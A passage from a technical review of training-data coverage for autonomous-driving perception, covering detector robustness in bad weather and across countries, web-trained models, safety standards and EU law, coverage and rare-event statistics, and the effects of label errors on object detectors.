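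Those detectors are now several generations old, but newer ones have trouble with the same conditions. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five detectors, including YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, on stop signs in a driving simulator (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). All five had been trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. Fog and low sun did the most damage. Partly covering the sign made the detectors' confidence scores disagree more, and combining an obstruction with bad weather lowered performance further. Every effect grew with distance.

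Vassilev and colleagues judged the detectors by whether the car could still stop in time. At 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second, their formula gives a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. The detectors' average confidence has to pass a threshold before the car gets that close to the sign. Bad weather makes this harder because the car must recognise the sign from further away while the detectors' range shrinks. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and the team used recordings from a real test vehicle only as a qualitative check.

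It is unclear how much of these losses more training data would recover. Fog removes information from an image, so even a detector trained in fog would score lower there than in sunshine. Measuring the share of the loss due to missing data would require a second detector trained in bad weather, and neither team reports one.

### German detectors on American roads

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examines how well lidar detectors work when moved between countries. It uses five driving datasets. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, and the other four come mostly from American cities, although one is partly from Singapore. The team trained a separate detector on each dataset and tested all five detectors on every dataset, so each test had a locally trained detector as a reference.

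The task was to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars, and a detection counted only if its overlap with the true box was above 0.7. On the easiest cars in Waymo's American dataset, the Waymo-trained detector scored an average precision (AP) of 85.3 and the German-trained one scored 11.9. On the German data, the Waymo-trained detector scored 13.1 and the German-trained one scored 82.5.

The detectors found the foreign cars but scored low because they drew the boxes badly. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap to 0.4 on the German data, the foreign detectors did about as well as the local one. A lidar sensor measures only the near side of a car, so the network has to estimate the full size from the cars in its training data. The best-selling car in Germany was a Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long, while in the United States it was a Ford pick-up about five metres long.

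Small errors in length, width and height can together make a detection fail the test. Suppose a pick-up is 5.3 metres long, 2.0 wide and 1.9 high, and the detector places a box of 4.3 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres with the same centre. Seen from above, the overlap is (4.3 × 1.8) / (5.3 × 2.0) = 0.73, which passes. Including height reduces it to 0.58, which fails. This is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose German-trained detector scored 45.2 on the easy Waymo cars when they ignored height and 11.9 when they included it.

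Wang and colleagues tried several corrections. The table shows the resulting AP for three-dimensional boxes around the easiest cars.

| Detector | Trained in Germany, tested on Waymo data | Trained on Waymo data, tested in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Average size difference added to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Further training on home scenes with cars resized to the foreign average | 53.3 | 48.7 |
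| Further training on 10 labelled foreign scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| True size given to each detected car | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Trained locally | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Giving every detected car its true size closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the local detector in both directions. This somewhat overstates the effect of a shift in average size, because the local detector had to estimate sizes rather than being given them. Resizing the training cars closed more than half the gap and required only the average dimensions of foreign cars, which a developer could get from sales figures. Adding the average size difference to the output often made the results worse, because the detectors had already adjusted their boxes slightly to fit the cars being detected.

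Most of the loss came from one narrow gap in the data, and ten labelled scenes were enough to recover much of it. The loss still matters for safety because a bounding box that is a metre too short can make the space around a vehicle look larger than it is.

Other differences between the datasets did less damage than one might expect. The detector trained on the Boston and Singapore dataset, which used a 32-beam lidar, scored 73.4 on easy cars in that dataset but 89.0 in a Californian dataset with a denser lidar. Both scores ignore height. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. Differences between training and use are therefore not always harmful, and developers can't tell from a list which ones will matter.

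### Why are web-trained models more robust?

If narrow data cause such failures, broad data might prevent them. The original CLIP, trained on 400 million images from the web, provided the first strong evidence for this. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later collection of photographs gathered in nearly the same way, while CLIP models lose about 6.

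Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out why. They considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the mix of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and CLIP's loss function. To compare models with different overall accuracy, they used a measure called effective robustness:

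ρ = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

The function β, fitted to many ImageNet-trained models, predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary test. Suppose β predicts 63% on the shifted test for models that score 75% on the ordinary one. If a new model scores 75% on the ordinary test and 69% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 percentage points.

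For the caption experiment, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on those images with the captions and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The captions did not improve effective robustness. However, the best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet itself, so the result is weaker evidence about models at CLIP's level. In a second experiment, they used simple word matching to turn the captions of 15 million other images into class labels, then trained a classifier on them. The classifier had no language model, but it matched CLIP training on the same images.

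Earlier work had shown that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That left the mix of images as the remaining explanation, and Fang and colleagues credit its greater diversity. Their experiments show that changing the source of the images changes robustness, but they are weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because image sources differ in many other ways, including whether they already contain pictures like those in the test.

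Many robustness tests use drawings or other artwork of ImageNet's classes, which are unusual for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs but common on the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the images in one sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, the web dataset used to train an open version of CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy also rose with the sketches' similarity to its training images, from 35% on sketches with no close match to 69% on those with an exact copy.

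Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's robustness came from training on images similar to the test images. They measured how close each test image was to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet, removed every closer image from CLIP's web training data, and retrained CLIP. The remaining images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so they conclude that close matches can't be the main explanation for CLIP's robustness.

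This result is compatible with the sharp fall that Udandarao and colleagues saw after removing similar images, because they removed far more images than the targeted method did. The 50 million images they removed made up a quarter of the dataset and would include many ordinary examples of the tested concepts.

Removing the closest matches to the test images can still leave many drawings in the training data. A sketch of a bicycle may be quite unlike a test sketch of a goldfish and still help a model learn what sketches look like. The same group's follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), therefore divided web images into two visual domains, natural photographs and "renditions" such as drawings. It trained models on each domain alone, and then on mixtures of the two in different proportions.

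Adding a small number of renditions improved performance on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs did. But models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score. The team had only 16 million renditions, which limited how far it could extend the experiment.

These results help explain how diverse training data contributes to CLIP's robustness. Part of that robustness comes from training on the kind of image used in the test, even without close matches, and training on a broad range of other images helps the network learn more from those examples. The experiments used classifiers and drawings, so applying the results to driving requires some extrapolation. They suggest that a network with broad training would need fewer foggy images than one without it, but would still need some.

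### Objects that are rare on the web

Models trained on web data may be able to detect classes that a driving dataset lacks. An ordinary detector recognises only the classes in its training labels, whereas an open-vocabulary detector takes an object's name as text and searches the image for it, much as CLIP matches names to photographs. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can do similar work. A developer whose dataset has no electric scooters could enter "electric scooter" as text, provided the model had learned from web images what one looks like.

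Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the concepts they examined were extremely rare relative to the size of the training datasets. They collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and eggnog, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. All 40 did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for larger models, so scale may reduce the problem.

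Collecting more data from another part of the web is unlikely to help much. Four of the training sets were gathered and filtered differently, yet the correlations in concept frequency between them ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, so concepts that are scarce in one tend to be scarce in the others.

*Roboflow100-VL* (2025) tests detection of concepts that large web datasets typically lack and that popular collections of everyday objects do not test. The leading vision-language models of the time struggled on it, though newer models may do better. The benchmark also gives models the kind of instructions a human annotator would receive, in words and pictures, and its creators see room for methods that use these instructions more effectively.

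Some objects that are rare on the road are common on the web. A horse on a motorway is unusual, but the web has plenty of photographs of horses, so a web-trained model has a good chance of recognising one. A temporary road sign used in a single region is probably rare both on the road and on the web, so a developer who needs the network to recognise it will probably have to collect examples.

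## How can anyone tell whether a dataset covers the conditions of use?

A developer can collect pictures of a regional road sign only after noticing that the dataset lacks them. To find such gaps methodically, developers describe the conditions in which the system will work, turn the description into data requirements, and measure the dataset against them. Gaps can go unnoticed at every step, because the description omits some conditions, the requirements simplify the description, and the measurement covers only the stated requirements.

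### From a braking rule to a list of distances

Existing safety standards do not fully fit machine learning, so regulators and researchers in several fields, including the EU's aviation safety agency, have been drafting additions to them. One of the more detailed is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York. It asks developers to derive data requirements from safety requirements, under four headings:

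- Relevant data match the intended use. For a car, the camera must sit where it will sit on the finished vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road.
- Complete data span the measurable dimensions of the operating domain. A car that drives at all hours needs images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on country roads and under street lamps.
- Accurate data have labels precise enough for the safety requirement. If a network must place pedestrians to within 50 cm, annotators need to know which part of a pedestrian to mark, and the guidance suggests the edge nearest the road.
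- Balanced data have a specified distribution over classes and over other features that matter. The guidance gives a medical example, a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men.

AMLAS does not specify how much data is enough under any heading. The developer has to write a report justifying the requirements, usually with expert review and statistics.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. They kept its operational design domain (ODD) as small as they could: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Their requirement on distance can be followed from the safety goal down to the images:

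1. Safety goal: the car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. Requirement on the network: it identifies the pedestrian in every valid scenario once the radar puts the collision less than four seconds away.
3. Measurable target: it identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
4. Data requirement: the images show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres.
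5. Data: the simulated pedestrians start to cross at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 metres.

The distances are consistent, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The 93% figure has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took it from a worked example in the York guidance and then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK.

They also varied the pedestrian's speed, angle and direction. Combining all the chosen values, and adding some walks along the road, gave 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, or 4,928 in total. The data requirements include every pace from standing still to running, but the slowest pedestrian in these scenarios walks at one metre per second. None of the scenarios has a stationary pedestrian, although the team describes this as a known difficulty for some detection systems.

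The eight figures are also divided among the datasets so that none appears in both training and testing. The network therefore trains on three figures, all adults, and the only child appears in the final verification data. This makes the test stricter, but the training data alone doesn't meet the completeness requirement (all types of pedestrian in the ODD), which only the collection as a whole satisfies.

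SMIRK also requires that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. A detector that missed 7% of frames independently would fail this requirement, because it would break the limit in about 4% of sequences rather than the permitted 1%. The team marks this requirement as unrelated to the data in its table linking requirements to data. That is doubtful, because gaps in the training data tend to cause repeated misses.

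### The nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800

The nine dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800, a car-industry document, cover more than the contents of the images. Abbaspour and colleagues describe these properties and search the publications behind well-known datasets for evidence of each. The table gives their ratings for three driving datasets.

| Property | Evidence that would support it | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
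|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Annotation rules, quality checks or a measured label error | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Completeness | Coverage targets, or checks for missing metadata | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Signs that the data correspond to the real things they depict | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data and checks for overlap | Partial | None | None |
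| Integrity | Controls against corruption and processing errors | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Representativeness | Comparison of the data's distribution with the ODD | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality | A policy on ageing, drift and updates | None | Partial | Partial |
| Traceability | Records that let others reconstruct how the data were used | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective, repeatable evaluation | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

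All three datasets have explicit evidence that the files are sound and the scores repeatable, but only partial evidence about completeness and representativeness, the two properties that concern coverage. The ratings reflect what the publications document, so a dataset may be better than its paper shows. All three datasets are research benchmarks, and a carmaker's internal data could be better or worse documented.

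The standard arranges the work on a dataset as a V. The left side covers three stages, in which developers write the dataset's requirements, design it by choosing its sources, metadata and share of simulated data, and build it. On the right side, they verify that the finished dataset meets the written requirements and validate that it suits its purpose. Maintenance follows for as long as the system is in use. During the three stages on the left, developers also look for ways the dataset could cause harm. One technique, the hazard and operability study, applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan. For example, applying "no" to pedestrians at night prompts developers to check whether anyone has arranged to record them. The technique takes a lot of labour and depends on the experts taking part, who can miss a condition in the analysis for the same reason they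 missed it in the plan.

Verification can be quite mechanical. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' examples, the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A dataset of 10,000 annotated images would meet this requirement even if they all showed the same sunny motorway. Reviewers are supposed to confirm separately that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the paper includes no calculation to show this.

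Their requirement on hidden pedestrians is an even weaker guarantee of coverage. It caps occlusion at 70% but sets no minimum, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view passes.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires data quality for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, says that training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must account for the system's particular geographical and behavioural setting, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify any gaps that prevent compliance. They may combine datasets to meet the quality criteria, so the wording does not rule out a split like SMIRK's. The article sets no numerical threshold and no method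 of measuring coverage.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and employment now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I has until 2 August 2028.

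Article 10 doesn't apply to cars from either date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the type-approval laws for motor vehicles in Section B. Under the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 10 isn't one of them. The Act instead affects vehicles through later technical rules. Article 104, reproduced in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) No 168/2013*, directs lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components in two- and three-wheelers and quadricycles. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under Article 10 to show that its pedestrian data are representative, and any such duty would have to come from type-approval law.

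### Counting combinations

The law and the standards discussed here set no threshold for coverage, so developers have to choose a measure themselves. The simplest approach is to tag each scene with attributes, such as weather, light, road type and the pedestrian's age, and count the values that occur.

Counting how often each attribute value appears in a dataset doesn't show which combinations of values are missing. A dataset may have many images of children and many night scenes but no image of a child at night. Nobody can collect every combination, because ten attributes with four values each produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and an eleventh would multiply that by four.

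Combinatorial coverage is a compromise that counts small groups of values. Ten attributes form 45 pairs of attributes, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720. The measure is the share of these that appear somewhere in the data:

pair coverage = value pairs found in the data / value pairs possible in the ODD

A single scene contains 45 of the pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover all 720. Triples are harder to cover because there are 120 × 64 = 7,680 of them. For the traffic-sign detector described earlier, Hawkins asks for every viable combination of six features. Requiring only pairs would reduce that list from 1,728 entries to 183.

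The method is good at identifying what data still needs to be collected. If a dataset covers 715 of 720 pairs, a developer can list the five missing pairs and send someone to record them, or explain why they cannot occur.

A dataset with a full score contains every pair, but it could still contain only a few dozen of the million combinations. If a detector fails when low sun, a wet road and pale clothing occur together, the dataset may include each pair of these conditions but no image with all three. Software testers accept this risk because many bugs depend on only one or two settings, but there is no general reason to expect a neural network's weaknesses to be so simple. The score is also the same whether a pair appears in one image or 10,000, and it leaves out any attribute that nobody listed. For example, SMIRK's grid covers every combination of its listed values but contains only eight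 people.

### Shares, and scores for each condition

A better measure accounts for how often each condition appears. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) define the operational design domain (ODD) by variables with permitted ranges, such as a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and weather that is sunny, cloudy or rainy. Each combination of values defines a subgroup of images. They compare the subgroup's share of the training data with its share of the ODD, and a large difference points to a gap. The same comparison can extend to the mix of classes within a subgroup and the variety of images within each class. For example, a dataset might have enough rainy scenes but few cyclists in them, or enough cyclists in the rain but all wearing the same yellow jacket.

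A low share does not always mean bad performance, as the previous section showed with skin tone and miss rates. Moustafa and colleagues therefore also set a performance target for each part of the ODD:

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Here s is the network's performance in condition o, τ is the target, and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. A network can fail this test because there are too few examples to judge it, which Moustafa and colleagues call a data gap, or because it performs below target, which they call a confirmed performance gap. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that the network detects at least 85% of pedestrians on wet roads at dusk. If the test set has only 20 such pedestrians and the network finds 18, there is a data gap. The network found 90% of them, but if every detection rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate exceeds 85% is only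 about 63%. If the test set had 2,000 such pedestrians and the network found 1,600, there would be a confirmed performance gap, because the true rate would almost certainly be below 85%.

A developer needs more test data to close a data gap, and more training data or a different network to close a performance gap. The paper presents this distinction as a concept, and obtaining the shares is harder than the formula suggests. To know that rain at dusk makes up 2% of the ODD, somebody has to measure how often it occurs where the cars will drive.

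The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data*, a short guidance page from York, calls for coverage of all operating scenarios and for performance on test data that is not much below performance on training data. Comparing the two scores can reveal that a network has memorised its examples, but it cannot replace a check of coverage because it won't reveal a condition missing from both datasets.

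### Coverage in a network's feature space

All these counts depend on attributes that people chose. The alternative is to let a network group the images. Before it outputs any boxes, a perception network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features. Images that it treats as similar have lists that lie close together. An engineer can run both the training images and new road recordings through the network and measure how far each recording lies from its nearest training image:

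feature coverage = share of road recordings within distance r of a training image

The distance r has no natural value. One way to set it is to hold some images of the same kind out of training and choose r so that 99% of them fall within r of the training data. If 6% of the new recordings then fall outside, rather than the expected 1%, they probably include something that the training data lack. The engineer can look at those images to find out what it is, even if nobody thought of it in advance. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend comparing features in a similar way while the system is in service, as an early sign of distribution shift.

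Unfortunately the measure misses differences that the network ignores. Many datasets lack electric scooters, for example. If a network has learned to respond to an upright human shape and ignore what is under the feet, its features for a scooter rider will be close to those for the pedestrians in its training data. The rider then counts as covered, although the network will misclassify them and probably underestimate their speed. Features from a different network, trained on broader data, may separate riders from pedestrians, but they reveal less about how the network in the car behaves. The method also needs recordings to compare, so it cannot reveal a condition that no car has yet filmed.

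Neuron coverage, an older measure, is the share of a network's internal units that a set of test images activates. Borg and colleagues describe two testing tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, that alter driving images to provoke errors and raise this share. High neuron coverage means that the tests have exercised much of the network, but no level of coverage guarantees that the images include a particular road situation, such as a child at night.

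### Estimating what nobody has seen

A dataset can still provide evidence about conditions that are absent from it. Suppose a developer has sorted 100,000 scenes into types and finds that 200 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene is of a type not yet seen is:

P(new type) ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of scenes) = 200 / 100,000 = 0.2%

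This works because the next scene from the road can be treated almost like a scene removed at random from the dataset. The remaining 99,999 scenes lack the removed scene's type only if it was the sole example, which is true of 200 scenes in 100,000. The next scene therefore has nearly the same chance, about 0.2%, of being a new type.

If each scene lasts ten seconds, a rate of 0.2% means that a new type of scene appears about once every 83 minutes of driving. That is frequent for a dataset that might score 100% on every attribute its developers listed.

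The estimate assumes that scenes are drawn independently from the roads where the car will drive, but consecutive scenes from one drive are not independent. A rare type of roadworks that appears in five scenes on the same afternoon doesn't count as a type seen once, so the estimate comes out too low. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the types. No scene is ever a new type if the only types are day and night, but almost every scene is if each difference in clothing defines a type. The estimate also doesn't distinguish harmless new types, such as a scene with an unusual hedge, from dangerous ones, such as a scene with a person lying in the road.

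### How many encounters without a miss?

Once someone has identified a condition, a developer can calculate how much testing is needed to show that the network can handle it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 30,000, this is about 5%, so a developer who sees no misses in 30,000 encounters can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n encounters without a miss is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If there is one miss, the same claim requires about 47,400 encounters.

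The rule requires few encounters when the target is modest. Showing that SMIRK meets its limit of 7% missed pedestrians would take only 42 independent encounters without a miss. Its verification data contain 1,848 scenarios but only three human figures. If the network has trouble with the clothing of one figure, the construction worker, it may miss him in many of his 616 scenarios for the same reason. Counting each scenario as a separate encounter would therefore overstate the evidence, and counting each frame would overstate it more, because frames within a scenario are even less independent.

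For a rare condition, the rule requires a great deal of driving. Shafiee and colleagues put thick fog at 0.01% of typical North American driving, which they use to explain why there are so few foggy images to annotate. At that rate, the 8,192 hours of driving in the largest NVIDIA dataset described earlier would include about 49 minutes of thick fog if they matched the North American average. If a car met ten pedestrians an hour in fog, recording 30,000 encounters would take 3,000 hours of fog, and so 30 million hours of ordinary driving. A hundred cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need just over a century to record them.

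Developers can seek out fog by sending cars to a foggy coast in the right season, and Shafiee and colleagues suggest using synthetic images. The calculation shows the burden of waiting for examples to turn up by chance, which is the only option for conditions that nobody knows to look for. When a condition is rare, developers have few examples for training the network and few for testing whether it learned.

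### Can the domain be specified at all?

All the methods that start from a list depend on someone being able to write it, which Abrecht and colleagues think is only partly possible. Engineers can list the lanes, signs and road users at a junction, then add lighting, weather, colours and textures, but they cannot specify the scene down to the pixels. An ODD is therefore a coarse description in words. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters to the network, and conclude that there will always be a gap between the data and the domain.

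They also suggest that developers use the ODD to plan where and when to record, and leave the low-level details, which nobody can specify, to vary at random on real roads. This favours recording in many real places over test tracks and simulation, where someone has chosen everything in the picture. In the catalogue of SMIRK's simulator, for example, all the construction workers were male and all the children were boys.

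Random collection is also limited by what Abrecht and colleagues describe as the problem of heavy tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probabilities of rare events shrink so slowly that together they never become negligible. In one imaginary world, each type of scene is 0.5% less common than the one before it, so the frequencies fall exponentially. In another, which has a heavy tail, the hundredth most common type is 1/100² as common as the first, the thousandth 1/1,000², and so on. After 100,000 scenes, about 200 types have been seen exactly once in each world, so the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.2% in both.

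| Scenes recorded | Chance of a new type, exponential world | Chance of a new type, heavy-tailed world |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 10 million | 0.002% | 0.02% |

A developer cannot tell from an estimate of 0.2% alone whether the frequencies of road scenes decline exponentially or have a heavy tail. If they decline exponentially, ten times as much data cuts the estimate to a tenth. In the heavy-tailed case, the same reduction takes a hundred times as much data, and even more if the frequencies decline more slowly. Real road scenes may follow neither pattern, so developers need to track how the estimate changes as the dataset grows instead of relying on one value.

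The usual answer is that safety does not require complete coverage. Abrecht and colleagues point out that unknown situations threaten every automated driving system, with or without a neural network, and that ISO 21448 was written with them in mind. The standard requires developers to validate before release that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, then to monitor vehicles in the field to check that estimate and catch risks that appear as the world changes. Monitors inside the car can add some protection by flagging unfamiliar input, as SMIRK's does when it rejects images that don't resemble its training data.

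This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the safety case depend on residual risk, which is difficult to estimate. With the same 0.2% and ten-second scenes, the car meets a new type of scene 0.72 times an hour. If one in a thousand of these ended in a crash, there would be a crash about every 1,400 hours. To keep crashes from this source below one in a million hours, fewer than one in 720,000 of these scenes could end in a crash. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take more than two million such scenes without a crash, each of a type still new to the network when the car met it.

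## What do wrong labels and leaked test data do?

Measures of how well a dataset covers its domain are reliable only if the labels are right, and test scores are reliable only if the test scenes are new to the network. The most widely used datasets don't fully meet either condition.

### Counting the errors in four datasets

The only sure way to find out how many labels are wrong is to label the images again, more carefully. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did this for KITTI, COCO, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. They bought 5,000 hours of work from an annotation company in India and divided the job into small steps:

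1. Three annotators in turn mark every object of one class with a point, including doubtful ones. Each sees the earlier points and adds what is missing.
2. Two annotators in turn draw or correct a tight box around the object at each point.
3. At least 11 annotators choose a class for each box or answer "can't solve". Their votes form a soft label, such as 80% car and 20% van.
4. Ambiguous objects get further votes, and experts remove duplicate boxes.

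The new labels contain 60% more objects than the originals on KITTI, 40% more on COCO, 9% more on Pascal VOC and 5% more on Cityscapes. When experts searched a sample of KITTI images for all visible objects, the original labels lacked 41.5% of them and the new ones still lacked 11.6%.

The table gives the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the number of those labels. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high and have a soft label of at least 80% for one class.

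| Dataset | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, large and clear | Misplaced boxes, all objects | Misplaced boxes, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

On KITTI, the number of missing boxes falls from 22,710 to 961 when only large, clear objects are counted. The higher figure also includes objects in regions that KITTI's creators marked "don't care" because they knew they had left objects there unlabelled. Many of the "missing" boxes are therefore deliberate, documented omissions.

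That doesn't make the lower figure right. KITTI's cameras have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 30 metres. A rule that ignores anything smaller leaves out most of the pedestrians a fast car needs to detect in time to stop.

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main error in all four datasets, which is true when all objects are counted. When only large, clear objects are counted, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones on every dataset except Cityscapes. Wrong classes are rare in both counts, at no more than 2.6% of the original labels.

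### Detector scores on the corrected labels

The same team took six detectors trained on original labels and scored them against both sets of test labels. The corrected test labels include only objects with a soft label of at least 80%, so doubtful objects can't explain the changes. These are the AP scores for two of the datasets:

| Detector | COCO, original labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels |
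|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable. This fits COCO and Pascal VOC, where only detectors with close scores changed places, but not KITTI, where Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first. On Cityscapes, it moved from fourth to second.

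Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector that had not been fine-tuned on KITTI. The original test counted its detections of distant, unlabeled cars as false, but the new test counts them as correct. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had all trained on KITTI's own labels, which treat such cars as background, and their scores fell by 39 to 51 points on the new test.

### What does a network learn from each kind of error?

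A missing box trains a detector to treat a real object as background. During training, the detector makes predictions at many places in the image, and wherever no labelled box overlaps a prediction, training treats "background" as the correct answer. Suppose the network gives a real pedestrian a score of 0.8. If she has a box, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If an annotator missed her, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and training adjusts the weights to lower her score.

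The other labeling errors have similar effects. An extra box trains the network to treat background as an object, a wrong class trains it to confuse two kinds of object, and a misplaced box trains it to draw boxes in the wrong place.

Researchers measure how much wrong labels harm a detector by adding random errors to a well-labelled dataset, retraining the detector and testing it on the original labels. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (Chadwick and Newman, 2019) was an early study of this kind, using KITTI. *Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach on COCO with Faster R-CNN. The table gives AP on a scale of 0 to 100.

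| Errors added to the training labels | KITTI, error probability 50% | COCO, error rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 37.4 |
| Missing boxes | 51.8 | 36.1 |
| Misplaced boxes | 50.2 | 35.4 |
| Extra boxes | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Wrong classes | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| Several types at once | 31.7 | 26.6 |

The rows aren't fully comparable across the two columns. The wrong classes on KITTI affect every object in half the images, and the last row leaves out class errors on KITTI but includes all four error types on COCO. KITTI scores also vary between training runs. For example, adding extra boxes to a quarter of the images gave a lower score (56.0) than adding them to half.

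Missing boxes reduce accuracy surprisingly little. Removing half of all the boxes on KITTI lowered the detector's AP by only 11 points. Cross-entropy helps explain why. If annotators miss a share m of pedestrians at random, the average loss on pedestrians who look alike is −(1 − m) · ln s − m · ln(1 − s), where s is the network's score for them. The loss is lowest at s = 1 − m. With half the boxes missing, the network therefore minimizes its loss by scoring a pedestrian at about 0.5, which is still far above the score for an empty piece of road. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so it changes little.

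A car's software has to act on the confidence scores themselves, whereas AP depends only on how they rank the detections. If the software ignores detections scoring below 0.6, a network trained with half the boxes missing could rank every pedestrian above every false detection and still report few pedestrians. Ryoo and colleagues observed that label errors tend to lower a detector's confidence and noted that AP may not fully reflect this.

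They also found that the effects of different types of error add up at low rates but compound at higher ones. With 5% of each type, the combined drop of 1.7 points was about the sum of the separate drops. With 20% of each, it was 10.8 points, compared with a sum of 6.6. The damage also depends on the training method. One detector they tested concentrates on the examples with the highest training loss, which normally helps. It beat plain Faster R-CNN by 0.3 points on clean labels but trailed it by 3.1 points when the rate of each error was 30%. Presumably, many of the examples it selected were hard only because their labels were wrong.

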